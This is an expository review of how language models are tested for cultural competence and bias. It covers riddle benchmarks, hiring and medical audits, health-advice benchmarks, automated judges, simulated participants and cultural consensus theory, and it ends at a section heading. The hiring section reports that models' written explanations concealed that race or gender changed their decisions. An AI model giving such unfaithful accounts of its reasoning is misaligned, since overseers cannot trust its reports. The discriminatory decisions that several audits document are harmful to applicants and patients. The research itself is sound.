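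*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) had people rate replies to 1,623 prompts for how appropriate they were in Arab culture. Fanar 2.0, an Arabic-centered model, averaged 3.83, and Gemini averaged 3.84. Fanar lost points mainly for inaccuracy, while Gemini lost them for a secular or Western point of view. Fanar might be the better choice for advice on modesty or family honor, where it did best, even though it is less accurate.

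### A test that could settle the question

There is very little evidence yet about newer models. Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a crossword version of the riddles, and it placed 88.3% of the answers correctly. This score is not comparable to Gemini's 79.4%, because a crossword reveals the length of each answer and some of its letters. The crosswords also left out several languages, including Buginese, one of the hardest.

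To find out whether the gaps are closing, researchers would need to give successive models the same unpublished questions and report the results for every community. *CulturalRiddles* comes close, but its riddles are public. Although Nguyen and colleagues ask developers not to train on them, outsiders will have trouble telling whether a future model that scores 60% in Lumasaba learned about the community or saw the answers. Even with a private test, researchers reveal the questions to a company when they send them to its model, so the company would need to agree not to keep them.

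Researchers would also have to rerun the older models under the same conditions and count refusals separately from wrong answers, so that they don't mistake caution for lack of knowledge. They would need more questions per community, because with 100 riddles and a score of 20%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Halving it would take about 400 riddles. Checking the answers is more manageable, since Nguyen and colleagues estimate that native speakers would need to review only 100 to 115 answers for each new leading model.

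If scores in Lumasaba and Mongondow rose from one model to the next, models would be improving for the people they serve worst. The gap would also be shrinking if those scores rose faster than scores for American English, on riddles hard enough that the American English scores still had room to rise.

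## Do test results predict how people are treated?

A model's score on a test of bias or culture matters to most people only if it predicts the advice and decisions they will get, and so far it often doesn't. A model that looks fair on one test can look biased on another, and even the group it favors can change from test to test. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, so researchers know little about how the systems in use at employers and hospitals treat people.

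### Short bias tests and realistic writing tasks

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether short artificial tests, which they call "trick tests", predict bias in the kind of writing people might request. They compared seven models on 40 occupations, 20 held mostly by men and 20 mostly by women.

In one artificial test, the model has to identify whom "he" refers to in a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The other two compare how likely male and female words are to follow a fragment such as "accountant is". For the realistic tests, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a particular job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and short texts for people learning English.

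The researchers scored both kinds of test with the same three measures. If $m$ is the share of texts about an occupation that feature a man and $f$ is the share that feature a woman, two of them are

$$\text{neutrality} = \text{average of } |m - f| \qquad \text{skew} = \text{average of } (m - f)$$

The third, stereotype, is the average share of texts that fit the usual gender for the job minus the share that go against it. A score of 0 is best on all three. Two invented models show how the measures differ.

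| | Nurses who are men | Engineers who are men | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 70% | 70% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Model 1 writes about equal numbers of men and women but gives every job to the expected gender. Model 2 shows no stereotypes about these jobs but writes about too many men.

Among the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three artificial tests. On three writing tasks, each scored with three measures, it was the least biased in two of the nine comparisons. A model picked at random from the three would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. Google's Flan-PaLM models showed a similar lack of agreement between the artificial tests and the writing tasks.

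The results of the realistic tests did not agree with one another either, so replacing the artificial tests with a single realistic one would not solve the problem. These models apparently had no general level of gender bias that a test could measure. A publisher of children's stories would need to test a model on stories, and a language school would need to test it on the school's exercises.

This is a small study of old models and one type of bias. With only three sizes of one model to rank, small differences can change the order. Lum and colleagues also wrote the prompts themselves, without a systematic review of what real users type. A skewed bedtime story may do harm, but it doesn't affect who gets a job or a loan, so the study doesn't show whether either kind of test predicts such decisions.

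### From regional stereotypes to choices between people

*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) compares stereotypes with choices in six recent models. The models first rated people from each of China's 34 provincial-level regions on eight traits, such as friendliness and intelligence, from 1 to 5. They then chose between two otherwise identical people from different regions in nine tasks, such as picking a student for an exchange program. A region's decision score was the share of its comparisons that it won. The researchers measured bias as the standard deviation of the scores across regions.

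| | Average spread of ratings | Average spread of decision scores |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Claude had the mildest stereotypes, but it and Qwen made the most uneven choices. GLM showed the reverse pattern. These results may seem to show that a model with mild stereotypes can still discriminate heavily.

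The way the decision score is calculated makes this conclusion doubtful. If a model always ranks the 34 regions in the same order, the top region wins all 33 of its pairings, the next wins 32, and so on down to 0. The standard deviation of the regions' shares of wins is then 0.30, the highest possible. Claude reached 0.30 in all three education tasks. But because the prompt forced a choice, a model with very faint preferences can also reach 0.30 if those preferences are consistent. The spread of decision scores therefore reflects the consistency of a model's preferences more than their strength.

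The ratings were more useful for predicting which regions would do well. On average, a region's economic output correlated at 0.81 with competence ratings and at 0.76 with choices in the work tasks. However, the question in the work tasks was which person was more likely to be, for example, a courier or a physician, so the answers were guesses about the world rather than decisions about applicants.

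In education, GLM's competence ratings clearly failed to predict its choices between students. The ratings closely matched those of the other models and correlated with economic output at 0.84, but the choices correlated with output at only 0.17.

### Hiring audits with opposite results

Hiring audits come closer to decisions that affect people's lives. Researchers give a model résumés that are identical except for a detail such as the name, then see which candidates it favors.

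*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), a well-known early audit, tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that their similarity can be measured. The researchers added names associated with Black or White men or women to more than 500 real résumés, then selected the résumés most similar to a job description. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and female names in only 11.1%. In some comparisons, Black men's names were at a disadvantage in every test.

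The result depended partly on the choice of names. In one version, the White names were more common than the Black names, as in the US population, while in another they were equally common. Changing how the names were matched could reverse which race had the advantage in most tests.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found bias in the opposite direction, favoring Black candidates and women whenever it appeared. The models they tested showed almost no bias in short prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White candidates with the same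 résumés. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

When the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, the gap with Meta's details disappeared. It returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. The explanations also did not reveal the bias. Changing the candidate's race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its explanations never mentioned either.

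Hiding names would not fully solve the problem, because some models also favored candidates in alumni groups of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown or Emory. In the open models, Karvonen and Marks found the internal signals that track race and gender and set them to a neutral midpoint. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points and also reduced the effect of the colleges, which suggests that the models had been inferring race from the college names.

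A larger audit from June 2026 found smaller gaps. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, modeled it on a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in a distinctively Black or White name. The models answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, so the gap was

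$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 2.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

The other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, either showed no significant racial gap or favored Black names by up to 3.01 points. Most of them also favored women. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

The average gap can be small even when many individual decisions change. Llama 3.1 8B had the 3.01-point gap, but it accepted only one of the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of them. Most of these differences canceled out in the average, but that doesn't help someone the model rejected because of a name.

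| | Models | Task | Who had the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Find the résumés closest to a job description | Mostly White and male names |
| Karvonen and Marks, short prompts | Chat models from 2024 and 2025 | Accept or reject | Almost nobody |
| Karvonen and Marks, realistic details | Mostly the same models | Accept or reject | Black candidates and women, by up to 12 points |
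| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Accept or reject | White and male names, by about 2 points |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 later models | Accept or reject | Nobody, or mostly Black and female names |

These results can all be correct because the audits tested different things. An embedding model measures similarity and may have had little of the post-training that teaches chat models to avoid discrimination. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the older bias and then moved closer to neutral. This explanation would fit their results, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after post-training.

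The prompt can also affect the result. Gao and colleagues used a short prompt that didn't describe company culture. Models looked fair with similar prompts in the study by Karvonen and Marks. GPT-5.4 mini might therefore still favor one group when an employer adds its own instructions. The job and the quality of the résumé can also change the result. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate for an anti-fraud job a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. A Claude model gave a well-qualified candidate for a human resources job a higher score with a male or female name than with no name.

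### Emergency cases that differ only in the patient's background

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, used the same approach in medicine. They gave models an emergency case with no social description, then the same case with the patient described as, for example, Black, unhoused, bisexual or high-income. They asked how urgent the case was, which tests to run, whether to admit the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

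This first version used 500 invented cases. *Nature Medicine* published a larger version in April 2025. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, the larger version covered nine models, 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half the cases were real.

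In both versions, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the patterns were consistent across all nine models in the published study.

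But the effects depended heavily on the question. In the first version, patients' backgrounds significantly changed recommendations for mental health assessments in all nine models, but urgency ratings in only two. A hospital that tested a model only on urgency could easily miss the effect on mental health recommendations.

Some differences may be medically reasonable. A doctor could have good reason to admit someone who has no home to recover in, but income is a poor reason to order or skip a scan. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences in the published study. Recommending more care for a group does not necessarily benefit it, since unnecessary invasive procedures carry risks.

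A study of three Chinese models, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, also found that bias varied with the task. Baichuan's cases for medical students were more likely than the other two models' to underrepresent ethnic minorities. Qwen's output suggested that women needed less pain medication.

### Health advice when users only imply their norms

Treating people well sometimes requires a model to give different users different advice. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether health advice respects norms that a user has only implied. It uses 60 simulated users, ten for each of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese).

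Each user randomly accepts or rejects each of a culture's values, and the values determine which norms the user follows. In the Afghan profile, for example, hesitating to ask questions is linked to two values, respect for authority and politeness. If accepting a value counts as +1 and rejecting it as −1, then

$$\text{position on the norm} = \text{sign of the average over its values}$$

Someone who accepts both values follows the norm, someone who rejects both avoids it, and someone who accepts only one is neutral. The test skips norms on which a person is neutral. This improves on benchmarks that assign the same customs to everyone from a country.

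The users reveal their norms over 18 conversations with an AI assistant. They never name their culture, but one might mention eating halal food or leaving decisions to an elder. The tested model reads these conversations and answers 52 questions from health forums. GPT-5.2 judges each answer against recommendations for that user. It was also one of the five tested models, and it adapted to users' norms best overall.

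| What GPT-5.2 received with the question | Success on norms the user follows | Success on norms the user avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The past conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| A list of the user's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

Most of the success on avoided norms, which Varadarajan and colleagues call "stereotype resistance", probably came from generic advice. GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% when it had no information about the user, and the conversations added only 3.0 points for norms that users follow and 4.4 points for norms they avoid.

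Listing the norms helped much more, so part of the problem is that the models miss the clues. Even then, GPT-5.2 accommodated fewer than a quarter of the norms that users follow. The models did worst for Afghan users, averaging 8.8% on a score that combines both kinds of norm.

These percentages may not match what patients would think, because no real users rated the answers, unlike in Samiksha. On a sample of 50 answers, the judge agreed with two human annotators 64% and 62% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74%. GPT-5.2 also wrote the simulated conversations and the recommendations. A good doctor might also decide not to accommodate a norm, for example by encouraging a hesitant patient to ask questions.

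CCBench tests advice, which is closer to real use than a quiz about customs. But Varadarajan and colleagues did not compare its results with the same models' scores on cultural quizzes, so it remains unclear whether a high quiz score predicts better advice.

### Evidence about systems in use

All the hiring and medical decisions above are simulated, as are the criminal trials in the dialect study by Hofmann and colleagues. These simulations show that a model can treat people differently because of their background, but not how often this happens when a recruiter or doctor uses a particular product and can reject its output.

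Evidence from actual use is scarce. Wilson and Caliskan wrote in 2024 that no outsiders had audited AI résumé-screening tools for racial or gender bias, because most vendors keep their systems closed. They mention one audit, done with a vendor's cooperation, that found no adverse impact, but its results are hard to generalize. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) notes that few laws require such audits. New York City has one that has been in effect since July 2023.

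Lawsuits may eventually produce better evidence. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated.

Research still relies mostly on simulations. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates its methods by reanalyzing Wilson and Caliskan's data. Mount Sinai announced in 2025 that its researchers planned to pilot models in hospitals. But *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, used 100 synthetic cases. OpenAI's study of users' names in ChatGPT came closer to ordinary use.

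### A field audit that could settle the question

Researchers would need to test the same systems in the laboratory and in use, then check whether the results agree. For hiring, they could follow Kline, Rose and Walters and send matched pairs of applications to employers that use different screening systems. The two applications in each pair could differ in name, dialect or college. Vendors would have to share each application's score, because researchers can't tell from a rejection letter whether the software or a recruiter made the decision. If employers also turned the software on and off at random, researchers could find out whether hiring is fairer with it than with recruiters alone.

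The researchers would also give each system the usual bias tests. If the systems with the worst scores also had the largest gaps in interviews, the tests would be useful predictors. The study would need many systems, because with only three or four, the two rankings could match by chance. If 10% of pairs of applications had different outcomes, measuring one system's gap to within a percentage point would take about 3,800 pairs. Twenty systems would need more than 150,000 applications, nearly twice as many as Kline, Rose and Walters sent.

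A hospital could first test a model without showing its recommendations to the doctors treating patients. The model would generate recommendations from each patient's real record, once as written and once with the patient's background changed. Physicians would then judge which differences had a medical reason. If the model seemed safe, the hospital could randomly choose which doctors saw its recommendations, then compare the tests ordered and the patients' outcomes between doctors who saw them and doctors who didn't.

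Researchers could test cultural competence by asking patients whether they understood a model's advice, found it acceptable and followed it. Comparing the answers across several models would show whether models that score higher on CCBench also give advice that people can use.

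## Can automated judges stand in for people?

Automated judges can compare answers with an agreed answer key and check plainly visible details. They are much less reliable at noticing wrong connotations or missing context. Their accuracy also varies so much between communities that good results for one are a poor predictor of results for another.

### The case for automation

Developers release new models every few months, and each model can produce any number of answers. The StereoTales study alone covered about 650,000 stories. One person taking two minutes to read and rate each story would need about 11 years of full-time work, and the models would be obsolete long before the ratings were finished.

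An automated judge can read every model response and apply the same instructions each time. It can also spare people from reading insults about their own group, a concern participants raised at Dagstuhl. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, since members of the same community often disagree.

A common compromise is to have experts write the scoring criteria and an automated judge apply them, as OpenAI did for IndQA. In principle, the experts then spend their time only on decisions that require their expertise.

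### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how this compromise worked at one American university. Three developers were building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching, with help from consultants at the university's teaching center. One of the researchers joined the team for 12 weeks in 2025 and observed about 71 hours of its work.

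The developers wanted examples of good advice for training and testing the chatbot. They gave up on recording real consultations because recording could have discouraged instructors from speaking openly. They staged a few conversations instead, but the transcripts needed too much cleaning. Then they built a program that simulated an instructor with a problem, and 18 experts, paid by the hour, typed replies. This produced just over 130 dialogues, too few for training, so the team used them to generate 1,000 synthetic ones, which nobody evaluated directly.

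The simulator was tiring to use, and one expert could manage only two or three conversations at a time because the problems kept repeating. That expert also worried about giving "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the work. Experts were willing to contribute partly because they trusted their own university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project.

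The team also held three workshops, each with two experts, to improve the judge's criteria. The experts had trouble remembering that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot. They could see where the judge's scores differed from their own opinions, but they couldn't change the wording and immediately see new scores. Most of their edits were minor.

Finally, the developers asked experts to rate the chatbot's replies. For each reply, an expert had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, and justify a score. This quickly proved too tedious, so the developers took over the rating, believing that the workshops had taught them how an expert would rate. They adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own.

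Relying on developers to check the judge was reasonable given the shortage of time, but it made the check weaker. If the developers overlook a mistake that a teaching consultant would notice, a judge adjusted to match them may overlook it too, and the two will still agree. The team also treated a criterion as less important when most replies got perfect scores on it. That makes sense for comparing models, but it could remove the only check on a rare and serious failure.

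This was a single team, and its chatbot was not about culture. The experts were paid and knew the people running the project. Community members without those advantages might find the work harder to sustain.

### Rubrics from three communities

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues asked much less of their participants. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, they held online workshops of about an hour with 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group discussed images of two objects:

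- **UK:** a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille.
- **Tamil Nadu:** the Pallanguzhi, a board game with rows of pits, and the Mridangam, a drum.
- **Kerala:** the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.

Blind participants worked with a partner of their choice, usually sighted, and the facilitator read out a description of each image. Participants first said whether the image was fit to show the public as an example of the object, then listed what a good image must include. They cared about whether the object would work, so they wanted braille that someone could read by touch and the leather straps players use to tune the drum.

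The researchers turned the points that participants agreed on into 48 yes-or-no criteria, between five and ten for each object. They left out disputed points, such as whether a guide cane can have red reflective tape. An image counted as appropriate only if it met every criterion for its object.

GPT-4o also wrote rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for the saree was close to the community's, but the one for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind reader, and the one for the drum omitted the black membrane that produces the right tone. A judge that applied the latter two rubrics perfectly would still score images wrongly.

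Giving a model more information about the objects would not settle every criterion. Braille notetakers can have a standard or a braille keyboard. Blind participants preferred images with the braille keyboard because they wanted to emphasize tactile culture and support their campaign for public investment in accessible technology. The final rubric accepted both keyboards, but a model with complete information about the device could still miss this preference.

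### How high agreement can mislead

Johnson and colleagues then used GPT-4o to judge 300 new images, 50 of each object. For comparison, the researcher who had led the work on each rubric applied it by hand. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the agreement a judge would reach by rejecting every image.

| | Appropriate, by human | Appropriate, by judge | Overall agreement | Agreement on appropriate images | Agreement on inappropriate images | Agreement if all rejected |
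|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 84% | 83% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 65% | 83% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 22% | 90% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 76% | 85% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | – | 83% | 100% |

Overall agreement was 78% to 88%, but for five of the six objects, rejecting every image would have done at least as well. The judge also approved too many images of every object except the Pallanguzhi, including 17% of the boat images, none of which met the rubric.

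Of the 50 Pallanguzhi images, the researcher rated nine good and 41 bad. The judge approved about two of the good ones and rejected about 37 of the bad ones, so it agreed with the researcher on 39 of the 50, or 78%. A publisher using this judge to choose pictures would discard most of the good images, and about four of the six it kept would be bad.

Youden's $J$, which Singh and colleagues used for etiquette, avoids this problem by giving good and bad images equal weight. A score of 0 is no better than chance. The judge scores 0.67 for the guide cane and 0.12 for the Pallanguzhi. However, the judge approved two of just nine good Pallanguzhi images, so its true approval rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 60%.

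When an image must meet every criterion, a single mistake by the judge is enough to reject a good one. The Pallanguzhi rubric has eight criteria. If the judge had an 83% chance of recognizing each criterion that was met, and its mistakes were independent, it would approve an image that met all eight only about 23% of the time ($0.83^8$).

The judge was much better at some criteria than others. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 43% of the time on the shape of the boat's stern and 39% on whether the braille was valid. For 10% of the criteria, agreement was below 50%. Some of these may be bad criteria for judging a picture. For example, people also find it hard to tell from an image what a drumhead is made of.

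GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers did not try to optimize their simple prompt. Current models may well read braille better. But overall agreement will still be a poor measure of any judge whenever good images are rare.

### Stories for five African communities

More recent judges did very well in some communities and badly in others. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges, including GPT-5.5, on 199 illustrated stories about managing diabetes in everyday life. The stories were in Portuguese for the Xichangana community in Mozambique and in English for four other communities. Nineteen community members scored stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for cultural fit, and the judges used the same scale.

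| | Human raters | Average human score | Correlation between judge and human scores | Judge's average minus human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

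The AmaXhosa averages came from only two raters, so noise could explain some of the low correlation. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the human scores' reliability. Ochieng and colleagues put that reliability at 0.77, so the correction would raise the best AmaXhosa correlation only from 0.40 to about 0.46. But it can't show whether the two raters were typical of their community, and a study with more raters might get a different result.

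The judges' larger error for Xichangana was scoring nearly everything too high. Community members objected that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian and that a character wore a hat to a hospital appointment, which they consider disrespectful. They gave the stories an average of 24.5, while the judges' averages were in the 60s. Correlation does not measure this kind of error, because a judge that added 40 points to every human score would still have a correlation of 1.

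GPT-5.5 scored the Xichangana stories 36 points too high and the Kikuyu stories 15 points too low, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct its scores for every community. The models in StereoTales similarly underrated some kinds of harm and overrated others.

The judges had no examples of how each community had scored other stories. Such examples might have brought their scores closer to people's, especially for Xichangana, where people and judges seem to have used the scale very differently.

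### Finding errors in longer texts

A single score does not show which mistakes a judge noticed. *JuICE* (2026) tests this with 1,050 stories, creative ideas and pieces of advice that models wrote for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two automated judges independently marked the cultural and linguistic errors in each text. The native speakers then reviewed the judges' marks and each other's, and the benchmark kept the 7,470 errors they accepted.

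Ten judges then searched the same texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 0.51. F1 combines the share of known errors that a judge finds with the share of its marks that match a known error. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had originally marked.

Judges caught some types of error more often than others. The six best judges found between 38% and 69% of factual errors about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of the places where a text left out essential cultural context. They also often missed wrong connotations. In one Indonesian story, for example, the scent of jasmine suggests peace, but many Indonesian readers would associate it with funerals and spirits.

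Checking facts online would not reliably catch the misuse of a cultural concept. One text correctly defines *han*, a Korean concept of collective grief, but then treats it as mainly about mourning the dead. A web search supports the definition but does not reveal the misuse. An automated fact-checker using Google Search scored only 0.12 on this benchmark, and a version using Wikipedia scored 0.20.

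The judges may be better than their scores suggest. Reviewers accepted 84% to 93% of the errors marked by the two original judges, compared with 64% to 87% of those marked by a fellow native speaker. The benchmark does not include every error, so a new judge can lose points for marking a real one that everyone else missed. But a judge's fluent explanation may have persuaded some reviewers to accept a doubtful error.

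People and automated judges could complement each other. In Bengali texts, Gemini 3 Pro marked an average of 9.5 errors, while people marked 2.9. In American texts, people marked an average of 2.4 errors, more than the roughly 1.6 marked by either judge. A judge could mark likely errors for people to confirm, but people would still have to read the text for subtler ones.

Giving a judge definitions and examples of each type of error helped a little. The share of subtle errors that Gemma 4 31B found rose by 6.8 percentage points, but it also marked more passages that were not known errors, so its overall score rose only from 0.43 to 0.44.

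### Simulated participants

Some researchers want models to replace study participants as well as graders. They tell a model to answer as, say, a blind woman, and treat its answers as if a blind woman had given them. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) argues that the way models learn makes this unreliable for two reasons.

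A model asked to answer as a member of a group may give an outsider's idea of that group. Online text seldom states who wrote it, so a model can't easily separate what blind people write about their lives from what sighted people imagine. Simulated members of a group can also resemble one another more than real members do, which is called flattening. If 70% of a group would accept a nurse's call and 30% would refuse, a model that always gives the most likely answer would produce a group in which everyone accepts.

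The researchers tested this argument with four models and 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), they checked whether a model's answers were closer to those of people inside or outside the group, and how varied the answers were. They found evidence of both problems. They also warned that telling a model to answer as a member of a group can reduce people to that one identity.

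For studies that use simulations alongside real people, the researchers tried replacing group labels with names associated with each group, and adjusting a setting that makes answers more random. More random answers are not necessarily more realistic. Flipping a coin for each simulated patient would produce plenty of disagreement about the nurse's call, but not for the reasons real patients disagree.

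These were older models, but newer research also gives mixed results. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), GPT-4o failed to reproduce people's biases and added its own. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that simulated opinion changes matched real ones only when researchers gave the models realistic starting opinions, and even then only for some models. Researchers would have to ask people for those starting opinions or already have good data on them.

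A more modest use of simulated participants is to test a questionnaire before people answer it. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) examines their reasoning to see whether different groups might interpret a question differently. A mistake at this stage does less damage because real people still answer the final version.

There is also a moral objection to replacing participants with simulations. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) argues that doing so conflicts with basic values of research with people. If a community has a right to a say in how developers test a system, even a perfect prediction of its members' answers would not give them that say.

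### What to automate and how to check it

The safest task to automate is comparing an answer with a key that people have agreed on. Automated judges could also check simple visual features and mark factual or grammatical errors for people to confirm, if a local test shows they do this well. Among the five African communities, the judges seem good enough to rank similar stories for Luo and perhaps Hausa.

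A local test needs enough examples of the rarer outcome. If only 10% of images are good and a judge approves about 80% of those, measuring that approval rate to within 10 points would take about 60 good images, so people would have to label about 600 in total.

Even a biased judge can help estimate an average score. People rate a random sample of the outputs, and researchers use the difference to correct the judge's average:

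$$\text{corrected average} = \text{judge's average for all outputs} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge) in the sample}$$

Suppose an automated judge gives 10,000 stories an average score of 65, and people score a random sample of them an average of 40 points lower than the judge did. The corrected average is 25. This correction works for a model's overall score but does not show which individual stories are good.

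The number of human ratings the judge saves depends on its correlation with people, $r$. If the judge's scores and the human scores are equally spread out, the correction needs about $2(1-r)$ times as many human ratings as using people alone. Some judges of the Luo stories had a correlation of 0.87, which reduces the number of ratings needed to about a quarter. For one judge of the AmaXhosa stories, the correlation was only 0.33, so the correction would need about a third more ratings than using people alone, and researchers would do better to ignore the judge.

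More tasks could become suitable for automation if newer judges, or judges given local examples, matched the ratings of a larger and more varied group of AmaXhosa and Xichangana raters. The judges would also need to catch missing context and wrong connotations about as often as native speakers do. Simulated participants would have to predict both the average and the range of people's answers in new studies, with the predictions made before those people took part.

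Researchers would need to repeat their checks of automated judges as the tested models change. If new models stop making obvious factual mistakes, a larger share of their remaining errors will be the subtle ones that judges tend to miss. A judge that works well today could therefore become less reliable as the models it grades improve.

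## Whose judgment should count when people disagree?

A larger sample doesn't settle whose view a model should follow when people disagree. Suppose 100 people judge whether a joke about a religious minority is insulting. Ten of them belong to the minority, and nine of them say yes. Nine of the other 90 also say yes. That makes 18% overall, so the joke would count as harmless in a benchmark that uses majority labels. Asking 1,000 people in the same proportions would still give about 18%, and someone would still have to decide whether the people the joke is about should count for more.

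### Estimating answers and knowledge from agreement

People sometimes disagree only because some know more than others. If most tennis players agree about a rule and people who never play give scattered answers, the players are probably right. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) turns this idea into a method, cultural consensus theory, for anthropologists who don't know the answers to their questions or which informants know most.

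The theory assumes that one set of correct answers applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that the questions are equally hard. Each person $i$ has a competence $D_i$, the probability of knowing an answer, and otherwise guesses among $L$ options. Two people who both know the answer will agree. If either is guessing, they still agree by luck with probability $1/L$. The chance that they agree is therefore

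$$P(\text{agree}) = D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{L}$$

If two people agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, the product of their competences, $D_i D_j$, is 2 × 0.82 − 1, or 0.64. If they are equally competent, each has a competence of 0.8. But one might know all the answers and the other only 64% of them, and we can't tell which is true from one pair's agreement.

Adding a third person makes it possible to work out each person's competence from how often each pair agrees. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 86% of the questions, Ana and Carl on 72.5%, and Ben and Carl on 70%. After the correction for guessing, the products of each pair's competences are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Only competences of 0.9 for Ana, 0.8 for Ben and 0.5 for Carl fit all three products. The method then estimates the correct answers, giving more weight to more competent people.

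Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The competence estimates correlated at 0.93 with scores based on the real answers, and the method got 39 of the 40 answers right. It failed on a question about the film *Spartacus*, whose star most of the students wrongly believed was named Burton. Adding more students with the same false belief would only have increased the method's confidence in the wrong answer.

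When people do share a body of knowledge, a small group can be enough. Nine people with an average competence of 0.7 can settle 95% of true-or-false questions at 99% confidence.

### When a group holds more than one culture

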